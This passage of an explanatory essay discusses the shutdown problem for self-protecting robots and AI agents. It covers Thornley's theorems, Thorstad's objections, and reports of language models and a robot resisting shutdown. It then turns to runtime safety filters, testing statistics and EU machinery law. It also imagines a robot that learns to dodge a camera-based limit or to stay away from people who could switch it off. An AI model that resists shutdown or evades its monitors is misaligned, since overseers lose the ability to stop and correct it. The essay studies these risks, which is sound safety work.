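The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about shutting down. Thornley's second theorem suggests that such an agent is hard to make useful if it can compare every pair of outcomes. In his example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent must prefer one run to the other in at least 30 of them, which gives it a reason to influence when it shuts down.

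Interfering with a button usually takes time or energy, which the first theorem doesn't account for. Thornley's third theorem shows that an agent willing to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something now to influence the button later. More patient agents will give up more. This is a problem because a robot needs patience for any long job.

A robot with built-in self-preservation meets the first theorem's main condition by design, since it prefers to stay on. There may be an exception if designers count a switched-off robot as having no unmet needs, because a homeostatic robot that could never reach its set points might then prefer to be off. This is an inference from the drive formula, and it means designers would have to decide how the formula treats a robot that is off.

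### Putting the stop command first

One proposal ranks stop commands above all the robot's other goals. For example, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that, after a shutdown instruction, blocking the shutdown always be the worse choice.

Ordinary numerical values cannot guarantee that a robot will always put obeying a stop command ahead of its other goals. If obeying the command is worth 1,000 and a delivery is worth 1, then 1,001 deliveries outweigh the command. *Non-Archimedean* utilities allow one kind of value to outweigh any amount of another. They can work like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A robot that obeyed a stop command and made no deliveries would then always rank above one that disobeyed and made a million.

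In the illustration with s, such a ranking would make the robot obey the stop command, however much it privately valued staying on. But the ranking can also give tiny risks too much weight. Suppose a robot has a 99.9999 per cent chance of receiving a stop command, if one is sent, when it is beside its operator and a 99.9998 per cent chance when it is in the next room. If the ranking covers these chances, the robot will stay beside the operator and never work in the next room. If the ranking applies only after a command arrives, the robot can work there, but it has no special reason to report a broken radio that would block the next command.

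If the stop command literally ranked above every other aim, it would also rank above people's safety. A humanoid that froze while lifting a patient might drop them. Designers would have to define stopping as reaching a safe resting state and decide whose commands count. They would also have to train the network to follow the ranking, which brings back the risk of goal misgeneralisation.

### Thorstad's objections

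David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that researchers have claimed too much about shutdown. He focuses on the use of the shutdown problem as a reason to believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

His first objection is that an agent may have many goals. Staying switched on may help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. The instrumental argument therefore depends on assumptions about which goals an agent has and how much weight it gives each.

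Thorstad makes a related point about Thornley's theorem, that an agent might generally prefer to stay on but still prefer to shut down once someone asks. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike disobeying a request, even if it doesn't mind influencing a shutdown button when nobody has asked for anything.

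Thorstad's second objection is that even if agents with many different goals tend to avoid shutdown, they wouldn't necessarily do so when carrying on would destroy humanity. Such a catastrophe would badly set back most goals that involve people. Anyone arguing that shutdown avoidance leads to catastrophe would have to show that the agent cares little about people, or that its other goals outweigh them.

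He makes a similar criticism of a mathematical argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. For each function that favours shutting down in a new situation, they construct another by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, the new function favours staying on. The chance of shutting down is then at most a half, and it falls as the number of such states grows.

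Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, no matter how many other things they could do with it. He thinks modern AI systems also carry lessons over to new situations. Brown and Young's results support that point, since their agents' preferences stayed orderly with unfamiliar objects. But a system can also carry over the wrong lesson, as the agent that ran past the coin did.

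Some language models did not always comply with shutdown requests in experiments that Thorstad reviews and in tests by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (*ShutdownMod*, 2026). Clearer instructions reduced this behaviour and in some cases removed it. Thorstad adds that the main study he examines put nothing important at risk, so it is weak evidence about catastrophes. Clearer instructions may not help with many robots, because a policy that takes in only joint angles and body tilt can't read them.

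Thorstad's third objection is that remedies can make agents less useful. He discusses a method by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues that trains agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The method rewards an agent for making each possible run length equally likely and for collecting as many coins as it can in the time it has.

Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run and 10 in a long one. An ordinary agent would always choose the long run and get 10. An agent trained by this method would choose each half the time and average 5.5. Both would get the highest possible score for usefulness as Cullen and colleagues define it, because that score compares each run only with the best run of the same length. If the long run offered 1,000 coins, the second agent would lose far more by sometimes choosing the short run, but its score would stay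 the same. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

Training a robot to have no preference about how long a run lasts could remove its reason to protect itself. Recharging and staying upright both make a run longer, so the robot would have no reason to do either if an empty battery or a wrecked motor counted as the end of a run. Its designers would have to distinguish being switched off by a person from breaking down, and train it to be neutral only about being switched off.

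Thorstad's objections don't all apply equally well to self-protecting robots. The second matters least, because a heavy humanoid that keeps walking towards a toddler after a stop command is dangerous even if it doesn't threaten humanity. The third is a fair warning, although a factory might gladly accept some lost work in exchange for a robot that stops reliably. The first is strong against the idea that any robot with a task will resist being stopped. It is much weaker against Man and Damasio's proposal, which supplies the assumption Thorstad finds missing, that self-preservation ranks above the robot's other goals.

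### Whether vulnerable robots accept correction

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist correction, but argue that vulnerable agents may be more willing to accept it because they share priorities with the people correcting them.

The reply is plausible for repairs. Suppose a robot has a 5 per cent chance of breaking down almost immediately and will otherwise run for another 1,000 hours. A technician can reduce that chance to 1 per cent by switching the robot off for an hour to inspect it. The robot would lose 1 hour of running time but gain about 40 on average (0.04 × 1,000), so it has a good reason to allow the inspection. A robot that could not break down would gain nothing from it. Vulnerability therefore makes the robot easier to stop for repairs, provided that it expects someone to switch it on again.

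Permanent shutdown is different, because the robot loses all 1,000 hours and gets nothing back. The agents that Christov-Moore and colleagues propose have a drive to avoid terminal states, and permanent shutdown would be one of them. Their caution about irreversible actions would give them another reason to avoid it. Changing a robot's goals falls somewhere in between, because the robot would keep running but might judge that its new goals made it less likely to survive.

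An agent could still accept permanent shutdown if it cared enough about the people it would otherwise harm. Its choice would again depend on how s compares with the harm, weighted by how much the robot cares about people. The "shared priorities" in the reply have to include that weight, because a robot and its owner may both want the robot to avoid fire and still disagree about whether to scrap it.

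There is very little evidence either way. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite experiments on whether agents help each other, including Yoshida and Man's, but nobody in those experiments tried to correct or switch off an agent. Chin mentions a December 2025 test in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found that a robot showed some resistance to shutdown. Instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. Nothing in Chin's account suggests that the robot was vulnerable in Man and Damasio's sense, so the test does not show whether vulnerability would have helped.

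Researchers could test the reply by adding stop requests to a simulation like Yoshida and Man's. They could train agents that can break down and agents that cannot, both with and without a coupled drive, then ask each to accept a short repair, a change of goal or a permanent shutdown. If Christov-Moore and colleagues are right, the vulnerable agents should comply with all three requests more often than the others. If vulnerability helps only when an agent expects to be switched on again, they should accept the repair more often than the others but the permanent shutdown less often.

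## Fixed safety limits around a learned policy

A stop button protects people only if someone notices the danger and presses it in time. Engineers can also surround a learned policy with fixed limits that act automatically. The policy still decides how to do the job, but a simpler program written by people can overrule it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that these limits are applied while the machine is running because testing and mathematical checks beforehand cannot guarantee that a learning system will encounter only behaviour its designers anticipated.

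### Switching to a trusted controller

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design with two controllers and a monitor that selects which one drives the motors. One controller performs well but has no guarantee. The other keeps the robot stable and safe but may perform less well. SafeFall hands over control in a similar way, but its protective policy and fall predictor are learned, whereas Simplex relies on a fallback that engineers can analyse.

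In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) first tried this on a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. A neural network normally controlled the motor. From the pendulum's angles and speeds, the monitor calculated an index that was 0 when the pendulum stood still and upright, and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback should be able to recover. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1, and returned control to the network only when the index had dropped below 0.1. With a single threshold, the two controllers might have alternated many times a second. When a strong push nearly made the pendulum fall under the network's control, the fallback steadied it.

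The guarantee holds only inside that region, which engineers have to estimate. Nesti and colleagues varied the numbers in their model by 5 per cent and found no point on the estimated boundary from which the fallback failed. This suggests that the estimate is cautious, though they acknowledge that sampling cannot prove it. Their monitor checked only the pendulum's current state and did not predict the next one, so a bad enough command could in principle have moved the pendulum outside the region in a single step, though this never happened in their experiments.

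A cautious estimate also has a drawback, because the monitor interrupts the network in states from which the robot could still have recovered. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce these interruptions by giving a mobile robot several fallbacks, which it chooses between according to the situation. They report that the system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

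Nesti and colleagues also tested a wheeled rover that could reach about 3 metres per second. A learned network drove it along a corridor while the monitor read distances from a laser scanner. As an obstacle got closer, the fallback capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In that time the rover would travel 10 centimetres at 1 metre per second, or 30 at full speed, before starting to brake. The researchers checked the front zones at close to full speed, but made the side zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops.

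The rover's network ran in a separate part of the computer, so it could not reach the scanner or the motors directly. The researchers simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover swayed towards the walls, but the speed caps took effect and the rover reached the end of the corridor without needing a stop.

A fixed limit is safer if the policy can't control the sensors the limit depends on, and this matters even more for a robot that keeps learning. Suppose a robot has to slow down whenever its camera detects a person, and its policy also controls where the camera points. If the robot earns more reward for working faster, it could learn to point the camera away from people. Nobody has reported this happening.

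*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) lets the learned controller keep learning while the robot is in use. A "student" learns by trial and error, and a "teacher" based on a physical model of the robot takes over when the student gets close to a safety limit. The teacher has to keep the robot within the limit, use only commands that the motors can carry out, and, by the end of its turn, return the robot to the zone where the student is in control. The student learns from recordings of these rescues as well as from its own attempts, and the closer the robot is to the limit, the larger the share of rescues in its training examples.

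The teacher takes over before the robot reaches the limit because sensors, computers and motors all cause delays. For example, if a robot must not tilt more than 20 degrees, the teacher might take over at 16. With a delay of 0.05 seconds, a robot tilting at 40 degrees per second would reach 18 degrees before the correction began. At 100 degrees per second it would reach 21, so the 4-degree buffer would be too small.

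Mao and colleagues tested their design on a real four-legged robot as well as in simulation. They criticise earlier designs for assuming that the fallback is safe, an assumption that may be wrong if the fallback's model does not match the real environment. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) describes a similar teacher that updates its physical model as the robot moves through changing terrain. Such a robot can keep changing how it walks, so its next step is hard to foresee, but people can still know how far it may tilt as long as the teacher works.

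### Shields that look ahead

A *shield* checks individual actions instead of replacing the whole controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after the learner corrects its choice only if that choice is unsafe. Both kinds should interfere as little as possible.

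The shield has to look ahead, because an action can be harmless in itself and still make an accident unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Suppose a robot near a staircase moves 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per step, and can change its speed by only 1 each step. From a speed of 3, stopping as quickly as possible takes it 2 squares, then 1, then 0, so it needs 3 free squares ahead.

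Suppose the robot is moving at speed 2 with 5 free squares ahead. If it accelerates to 3, it will have only 2 free squares left and will be unable to stop before the edge. If it stays at speed 2, it will have 3 squares left and need only 1 to stop. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration and allows the steady speed, although both leave the robot on solid floor after the next move. Engineers can work backwards from the edge to find every state in which a fall is unavoidable, and block the actions that lead to those states.

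The guarantee holds however the learner works and however little it has learned, including early in training, when it still makes many mistakes. But the guarantee depends on a model of what each action can lead to. The model can be crude as long as its errors overstate the danger. If the staircase floor is wet and the robot needs 5 squares to stop, a shield calculated for a dry floor will allow actions that send the robot over the edge.

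### Limits that tighten with distance

Robots move continuously, and a *control barrier function* gives them a limit that tightens gradually. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a robot hand that must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance in metres. The barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and the gain α determines how quickly the hand may use up its remaining margin. At 0.8 metres, h is 0.3. With a gain of 2 per second, h may fall by no more than 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 per second, so the hand may approach at no more than 0.6 metres per second.

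| Distance to the person | Remaining margin h | What the condition allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | Approach at up to 2.0 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 | Approach at up to 0.6 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 | Approach at up to 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | No approach |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 | Retreat at 0.2 m/s or faster |

A hand that always approached at the highest permitted speed would have a margin of 0.3 × e⁻²ᵗ metres after t seconds. After one second it would be about 54 centimetres from the person, and it would keep getting closer to 50 centimetres without reaching it. Engineers call the safe region *forward-invariant* because a robot that starts inside it and obeys the condition stays inside.

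*CBF-RL* (2025) describes the usual way to enforce the condition, which is a safety filter that changes the proposed command as little as possible. Suppose the robot's hand is 0.8 metres from a person, and the learned policy commands it to move towards them at 1 metre per second and sideways at 0.4. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.6 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the person is also stepping towards the hand at 0.4 metres per second, the filter limits the hand's approach speed to 0.2.

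A filter that stays on during service provides the guarantee, but the policy may never learn to respect the limit by itself. Blocking too many actions in training can also keep a humanoid from discovering efficient movements. To teach the policy the limit, *CBF-RL* filters actions during training and adds a reward for staying safe. A humanoid trained this way climbed stairs, and the researchers report that it still behaved safely without the filter. But removing the filter also removes the separate check on each command, and the policy can still fail in unfamiliar situations, like any other learned policy.

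### Where the guarantee ends

The condition applies to the distance the robot measures. If its camera overestimates distances by 0.2 metres, the robot's hand is allowed to approach a person 0.6 metres away at 0.6 metres per second instead of 0.2, and it will stop only 0.3 metres from them. Engineers can compensate for an error of known size by raising the limit to 0.7 metres, but this does not help if the camera misses the person altogether.

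The robot also has to be physically able to slow down as quickly as the filter requires. A hand 0.8 metres from a person, approaching at the highest permitted speed of 0.6 metres per second, has to slow down at 1.2 metres per second squared. If it is carrying a heavy box and manages only 0.4, it travels 45 centimetres before stopping and ends up 35 centimetres from the person. A larger gain makes this problem worse. With a gain of 10, the hand could approach at 3 metres per second from the same distance and would have to brake at 30 metres per second squared, about three times the acceleration of gravity.

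In some states, no command satisfies the condition. Suppose a humanoid topples and its body carries its hand towards a bystander at 2 metres per second, while the arm can pull the hand back at only 1 metre per second. The hand still approaches at 1 metre per second, above the limit of 0.6. In free fall, the motors can move the limbs relative to one another but cannot change the path of the robot's centre of mass. Designers have to decide beforehand what the filter does when no command satisfies the condition. It could choose the command that exceeds the limit by the least, or hand control to a falling policy that takes people into account. Looking further ahead would help the robot avoid some of these states, but not those caused by an unexpected shove.

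### Reflexes beside a learner

In some designs, a built-in defence influences the learned policy but cannot overrule it. These designs draw on animal research, in which a learned fear can make withdrawal more likely even when another action would bring more reward. The Oxford neuroscientist Ben Seymour and a colleague, Elfwing, proposed MaxPain, a robot-learning method that learns to predict reward and punishment separately. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) reports that a later version navigated mazes better with a simulated TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled robot.

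In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Seymour and others at Oxford and the Korean university KAIST measured the drawbacks of such a bias. Their simulated agent had to cross a grid to a goal worth +1, and each painful square on the way subtracted 0.1. The agent combined learned values with a built-in tendency to withdraw from places where it had come to expect pain. The tendency had weight ω, and the learned values had weight 1 − ω.

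Suppose the learned value of going forward is 0.6 and that of going back is 0.2, while the built-in tendency assigns 0.5 to going back and nothing to going forward. If the built-in tendency has a weight ω of 0.1, forward scores 0.54 and back scores 0.23. With ω at 0.5, forward scores 0.30 and back scores 0.35, so the agent becomes more likely to retreat even though its learned value for going forward is higher. The researchers let agents with different weights learn for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten runs.

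| Weight on built-in avoidance | Pain during learning | Steps needed to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | More than at 0.5 | Fewer than at 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Least of the three fixed weights | More than at 0.1 |
| 0.9 | Worse than at 0.5 | Many, because the agent lost track of the goal |
| Flexible, settling at 0.42 | Almost as little as at 0.5 | Far fewer than at 0.5 or 0.9 |

The flexible weight rose when the agent's recent predictions had been poor, which made the agent cautious in unfamiliar places and bolder later. The weight did not fall to zero, because one move in ten went wrong at random, so some uncertainty always remained.

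In a second maze, the agent could take a reward of 0.1 on one side, or cross painful squares on the other, losing at least 0.5, to reach a reward of 1. Without the bias, it chose both sides about equally often. A strong fixed bias kept it from learning how valuable the larger reward was. Mahajan and colleagues see a benefit in this, because later rewards cannot cancel the memory of punishment, and an animal or robot that suffers fatal damage has no later rewards. But they accept that a single system that weighted punishment more heavily might behave similarly. The bias makes damage less likely but does not set a firm limit on it, and the experiments covered only pain to the agent itself.

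The researchers also looked for a flexible bias in 28 people, who had to touch or avoid virtual jellyfish that could trigger painful shocks. Simple measures of their choices and reaction times showed no significant effect, but a model with a flexible bias fitted the data better than one with a fixed bias. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) built a related navigation system, in which radio signals steer agents away from hazardous areas and a low battery increases the penalty for wasteful behaviour. They report that it operated more safely and learned faster than standard methods, again in simulation.

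A master's thesis from the University of Bologna, *Instinct and reflex inspired safety mechanisms for adaptive robots* (Bertoni, 2026), adds ready-made reflexes to a simulated Thymio, a small wheeled teaching robot that learns while it works. Its neural network learns to avoid obstacles by trying random changes to its settings, which can make the robot drive badly for a while. Bertoni proposed six protective mechanisms and built five, which guard against falling off edges, fast crashes, overheated motors, extreme temperatures and steep slopes.

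Each reflex produces a velocity (a direction and a speed), which the robot adds to the velocity from its network. If the network drives forward at full speed and the crash reflex pushes back at half speed, the robot continues forward at half speed. The learning program scores the robot's actual wheel speeds, so settings that keep triggering the reflex tend to score worse, which favors settings that need it less.

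Adding the arrows also means that other commands can outweigh a reflex. If the network is driving forward at full speed, the falling reflex pushes back at full speed and the two cancel out. If there is also a wall just behind the robot, the crash reflex pushes it forward at half speed, and it goes over the edge. This follows from the rules in the thesis, but Bertoni does not report it as a result. She does report that the robot sometimes fell because it detected an edge too late, and she suggests a stronger or longer-lasting reflex, which she had not yet evaluated.

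The reflexes against falling and crashing worked best. Those against heat and slopes failed when the robot approached the danger backwards, because it could not tell which side the danger was on. Bertoni also had to give the simulated robot ground sensors at the back and sides that a real Thymio lacks. Her discussion gives no success rates, and one student's work on one simulated robot cannot show how much such reflexes would reduce damage elsewhere. The work is useful because it shows that reflexes are easy to add to a learning robot, and what goes wrong when they have no order of priority.

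### Ranking people above parts

Ranking a robot's aims matters more when one of them is to protect people. The simplest method combines all the aims into one score. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, describe methods that multiply a risk by a weight and subtract the result from the expected reward. A designer could weight and subtract both damage to the robot and harm to people in this way.

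Suppose a toppling robot can fall to the left and break a sensor head worth €8,000, or fall to the right and bruise a bystander. If its designers count a bruise as €2,000, the robot will fall on the bystander. If they count it as €10,000, the robot will fall to the left to avoid a certain bruise, but it will still fall to the right when the chance of a bruise is below 80 per cent, because the average cost is then less than €8,000. At €1 million per bruise, it will still fall to the right when the chance is below 0.8 per cent.

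A small risk may be acceptable, since people accept small risks from machines every day. The main problem with the calculation is that the acceptable risk depends on the price of the part. If the manufacturer fitted an €80,000 head and changed nothing else, the last robot would accept a risk of 8 per cent.

A strict ranking, like the one proposed for stop commands, would put people's safety first, however badly the robot damaged its head. But the robot would then wreck itself to reduce someone's chance of a bruise from 1.1 to 1.0 in a million. No robot can estimate risks that precisely, so errors in the estimates would often decide which fall it chose.

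Setting a limit on the risk to people avoids much of this. Mahajan and Seymour describe *constrained* methods, which keep the cost separate from the reward and limit the cost. A designer might allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury per fall. The robot would choose the least damaging fall that met the limit or, if none did, the fall with the lowest risk to people. The limit must apply to each fall, because the average could be 1 in 10,000 even if one fall in every hundred carried a 1 per cent risk.

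To use such a limit, designers also need measurements of injury risk, which the falling policies of Shi and colleagues and Meng and colleagues did not have. Choosing the limit means deciding how much risk people should bear, and that decision should not be left to whoever sets the reward weights.

Even a very large penalty for safety violations may not make a system always put safety ahead of performance. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps a driving system's average "fear" signal below a set level and makes the penalty large enough that every drive with a violation scores below every safe one. For example, if each of 100 steps can earn between −1 and 1, a penalty of 201 is enough. But this ranks completed drives, and a system usually has to choose between plans before it knows how they will turn out. A system that maximizes its average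 score would reject a safe plan that scores 50 for one that normally scores 52 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation scoring −300, because the second plan still averages about 51.6.

The limits themselves also need an order of priority. Suppose a humanoid and a person are carrying a wardrobe downstairs, with the person below, and the robot's elbow motor reaches its temperature limit. If a rule protects the motor by cutting its power, the robot will drop the wardrobe on the person. The robot should let the motor burn out if necessary, and someone has to write that exception in advance.

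### How long the list has to be

One objection to fixed limits is that they bring back the problem that learning was meant to solve. Designers could not list every danger when they wrote fixed responses, and now they have to list every limit. The usual reply is that a short list of forbidden outcomes is easier to write than a full list of responses. For example, the limit "Keep the hand at least half a metre from people" covers a person who is standing, kneeling or coming round a corner, and the policy can find a different way to comply each time. Ashby's law restricts what a robot can achieve with a few fixed responses, but here the learned policy supplies the responses.

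This reply is convincing for outcomes that a robot can measure and that are nearly always bad, such as excessive force, speed or tilt. Even then, part of the difficulty remains, because the shield needs a model that predicts which actions lead to those outcomes. A designer can forbid falling downstairs in one sentence, but to enforce that rule the shield needs to predict how far the robot will slide on a wet floor.

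The reply is weaker when an outcome is bad only in some situations. The half-metre limit would prevent a care robot from handing someone a cup or helping them out of a chair. Designers could allow contact for certain tasks, speeds and parts of the body, but each exception brings the list closer to the catalogue of situations they were trying to avoid writing.

Other outcomes are easy to recognise but hard to express as a formula. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot arm has to lift a bag without spilling its contents, using only camera images. Engineers can train a filter to detect danger in such images, but a filter that simply switched to a safe policy prevented the spill by stopping the robot from lifting the bag. The paper proposes smoother corrections and notes that a filter trained mostly on cautious behaviour evaluates the ordinary policy's actions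 inaccurately. A learned limit therefore depends on its training examples, as a learned policy does.

A list of limits also doesn't protect against harms that nobody thought to include. The humanoid that waited behind a technician with its warning light off would have satisfied the half-metre limit until its battery ran out and it fell on him.

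## Testing, approving and supervising robots that learn

Testing can reveal a danger that nobody put on a list of limits, but only if it occurs during the tests. Suppose engineers push over a humanoid 3,000 times among instrumented dummies, and the robot never hits a dummy hard enough to injure a person. If the true injury rate were 1 in 1,000 falls, the chance of 3,000 harmless falls in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The result therefore supports, at 95 per cent confidence, a rate of at most about 1 in 1,000.

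For any large number n of independent trials without an injury, the limit is about 3/n. If one fall caused an injury, the engineers would need about 4,740 falls to reach the same conclusion. Some unsafe robots will also pass by luck. If 100 models each caused an injury in an average of 1 fall in 1,000, about five would pass the 3,000-fall test.

Testing for rarer injuries soon becomes impractical. If each fall takes two minutes, including picking the robot up, 3,000 falls take 100 hours. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take 3 million falls, or more than 11 years of nonstop testing. The emergency-stop electronics in the Siemens study have an estimated 5 dangerous failures per billion hours. Nobody could confirm that rate by running them, because it would take 600 million hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate such rates from the known failure rates of simple parts.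 A neural network has no parts of that kind, so its testers depend much more on trials.

Simulating falls is inexpensive, but the results put an upper limit on the injury rate only in the simulator. HoST, for example, reliably got a robot to its feet in simulation but rarely did so on a real mat.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Shi and colleagues ran about 16,000 simulated tests per controller, but these covered only 162 situations. If a robot nearly always did the same thing in the same situation, 16,000 harmless runs would provide little more evidence than 162 independent trials, which support a limit of about 1.8 per cent.

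The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 falls happened on stairs, the limit for stairs is based on those 30 alone and rises to about 1 injury in 10 falls. In a building where half of all falls happened on stairs, the robot could injure someone in nearly 5 per cent of its falls without contradicting the test results.

### When the policy changes

A test result is evidence about the version of the policy that engineers tested. An update may make the robot safer, but falls recorded with the old version cannot show this, because the new version might fall differently. Engineers can keep some of the old evidence by running both versions in the same simulated situations and repeating the real falls only where the movements differ. They would still miss any difference that appears only in situations the simulator leaves out.

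A robot that keeps learning in service can change faster than engineers can test it. If it updates its policy every night, they would have to complete 100 hours of fall tests each night. If 200 robots learn separately, the engineers would have 200 policies to test.

Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. Suppose a company tests 20 versions, each with an injury rate of 1 in 1,000 and therefore a 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A company that keeps adjusting a policy until a version passes cannot claim the usual 95 per cent confidence in that version.

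The simplest solution is to freeze the policy. The test results then stay valid as long as the robot's body and surroundings remain similar to those in the test, but worn feet or a new floor can change how it behaves. Freezing also preserves mistakes. If the robots fall badly on wet tiles, they will all keep doing so until someone approves a new version.

Re-testing every version lets engineers correct such mistakes, and it is practical if they group changes into a few releases a year. Between releases, the robots can record their experience, and engineers can use it to train the next version without changing the policy the robots are using.

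A third possibility is to let the policy change within stated limits and to test whether those limits hold. If a safety filter limits the speed of a robot's hand near people whatever the policy commands, tests of the filter remain useful after the policy changes. But learning can change how often the robot depends on the filter. Suppose the filter misses 1 dangerous command in 100,000. If the policy issues 10 dangerous commands a day, one gets through about every 27 years. If the robot learns to work faster by moving up to the speed limit and issues 1,000 a day, one gets through about every 100 days, although the filter is as reliable as before. Engineers therefore need to monitor how often the filter intervenes and stop the learning if it starts to intervene more often.

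One robot can combine these approaches. Freezing the policy that controls how it falls makes sense, because trying new ways of falling while in service could hurt someone. It could keep learning which corridors are quiet, as long as it stays in a mapped area and under a speed limit.

### Supervisors who cannot react in time

Nobody can approve a robot's protective movements one by one. A policy that issues 50 commands a second issues 1.44 million in an eight-hour shift. In simulation, SafeFall's predictor detected falls an average of 0.41 seconds before impact. A person waiting with a finger on a button needs about a quarter of a second to react to a light, but someone who first has to notice a problem and decide what to do usually needs a second or more, by which time the robot has hit the floor.

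People can also fail to act when they have plenty of time. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Massachusetts, where a man's clothing caught at the bottom of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. One accident does not show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to count on bystanders to stop a robot.

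A supervisor can do more by setting limits before the robot starts work, reading its logs and deciding whether to install an update. The logs are harder to interpret when nobody designed the protective behaviour. A supervisor can look up the written rule that makes a robot step back, but no such rule explains the G1's bent arms or a homeostatic robot's habit of waiting near its dock.

The supervisor of a robot that has learned to protect itself needs a catalogue of the protective movements that appeared in training and testing, with videos and the conditions that produced them. Otherwise, the supervisor may think a humanoid is broken when it turns its waist 180 degrees as it falls. A live display could also show when the robot is protecting itself and which measurement is outside its normal range.

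The supervisor also needs to look for slow changes by comparing, from month to month and between versions, where the robot goes, which tasks it gives up and how often its filter intervenes. A log of injuries and emergency stops would not show that a robot was gradually spending less time near people who could switch it off, or abandoning more errands to save its battery.

The reason shown on the display may also be wrong. If a humanoid stepped back from a nurse while its knee was hot, engineers can load the same version of the policy, feed it the recorded sensor readings and change only the temperature. If the policy still commands a step back when the knee is cool, the heat was probably not the cause. This check is imperfect, because changing one reading can create a combination that the policy was never trained on. Recording a hundred sensor readings 50 times a second takes only about 70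 megabytes an hour, although camera images need far more. A robot that keeps learning must also save its policy each time it changes, or the engineers will be testing a different network from the one that was controlling the robot when it stepped back.

### What European law requires

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will set safety requirements for most new machinery sold there, including many robots. Under its special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", control systems must keep the machines within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Heute's *Mähroboter*, an Austrian newspaper article, gives the example of a robot mower that learns in the garden but must not start mowing the pavement as well.

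Under another rule, which covers every machine, neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could create a hazard. Together, these rules allow a robot to learn within limits that the manufacturer must work out before selling it.

Under European Union law, the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, from the ways the robot is intended to evolve. The recitals that explain the law say the assessment should also cover planned software updates. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" must have the machine assessed again. This is a change that the manufacturer did not plan, that adds to the risk and that requires new protective measures. If the manufacturer planned the learning, this rule therefore does not require a new assessment, however much the robot's movements change. If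 learning produces an unplanned change, it is unclear who has made the modification.

According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A safety function guards against risk, which the regulation defines in terms of injury or damage to health. Long and colleagues' learned emergency stop is therefore a clear candidate for this assessment. A policy that only protects the robot's own head in a fall probably isn't, unless the manufacturer also relies on it to protect bystanders.

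The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a frozen policy. The testing company Intertek (2025) explicitly includes policies that engineers trained by reinforcement learning and then froze, because their behaviour came from learning. Intertek's interpretation is not official, and the company sells assessments. The term "self-evolving" and the rule about staying within a movement space better fit a robot that learns in service. But a frozen network can be just as hard to inspect, which is a good reason for an outside assessment. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that draft chapters of an official guide to the regulation have appeared, and the finished guide may settle the question. Until then, a cautious manufacturer would arrange an outside assessment for a frozen policy that performs a safety function.

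Some of the regulation's general requirements are hard for humanoids to meet. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, but cutting a humanoid's power can make it fall. After an ordinary stop, the motors must lose power, but they may stay powered where operation requires it, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stop. Machines must also be stable enough not to fall over. No walking robot can guarantee this, but the regulation requires manufacturers only to come as close as current technology permits.

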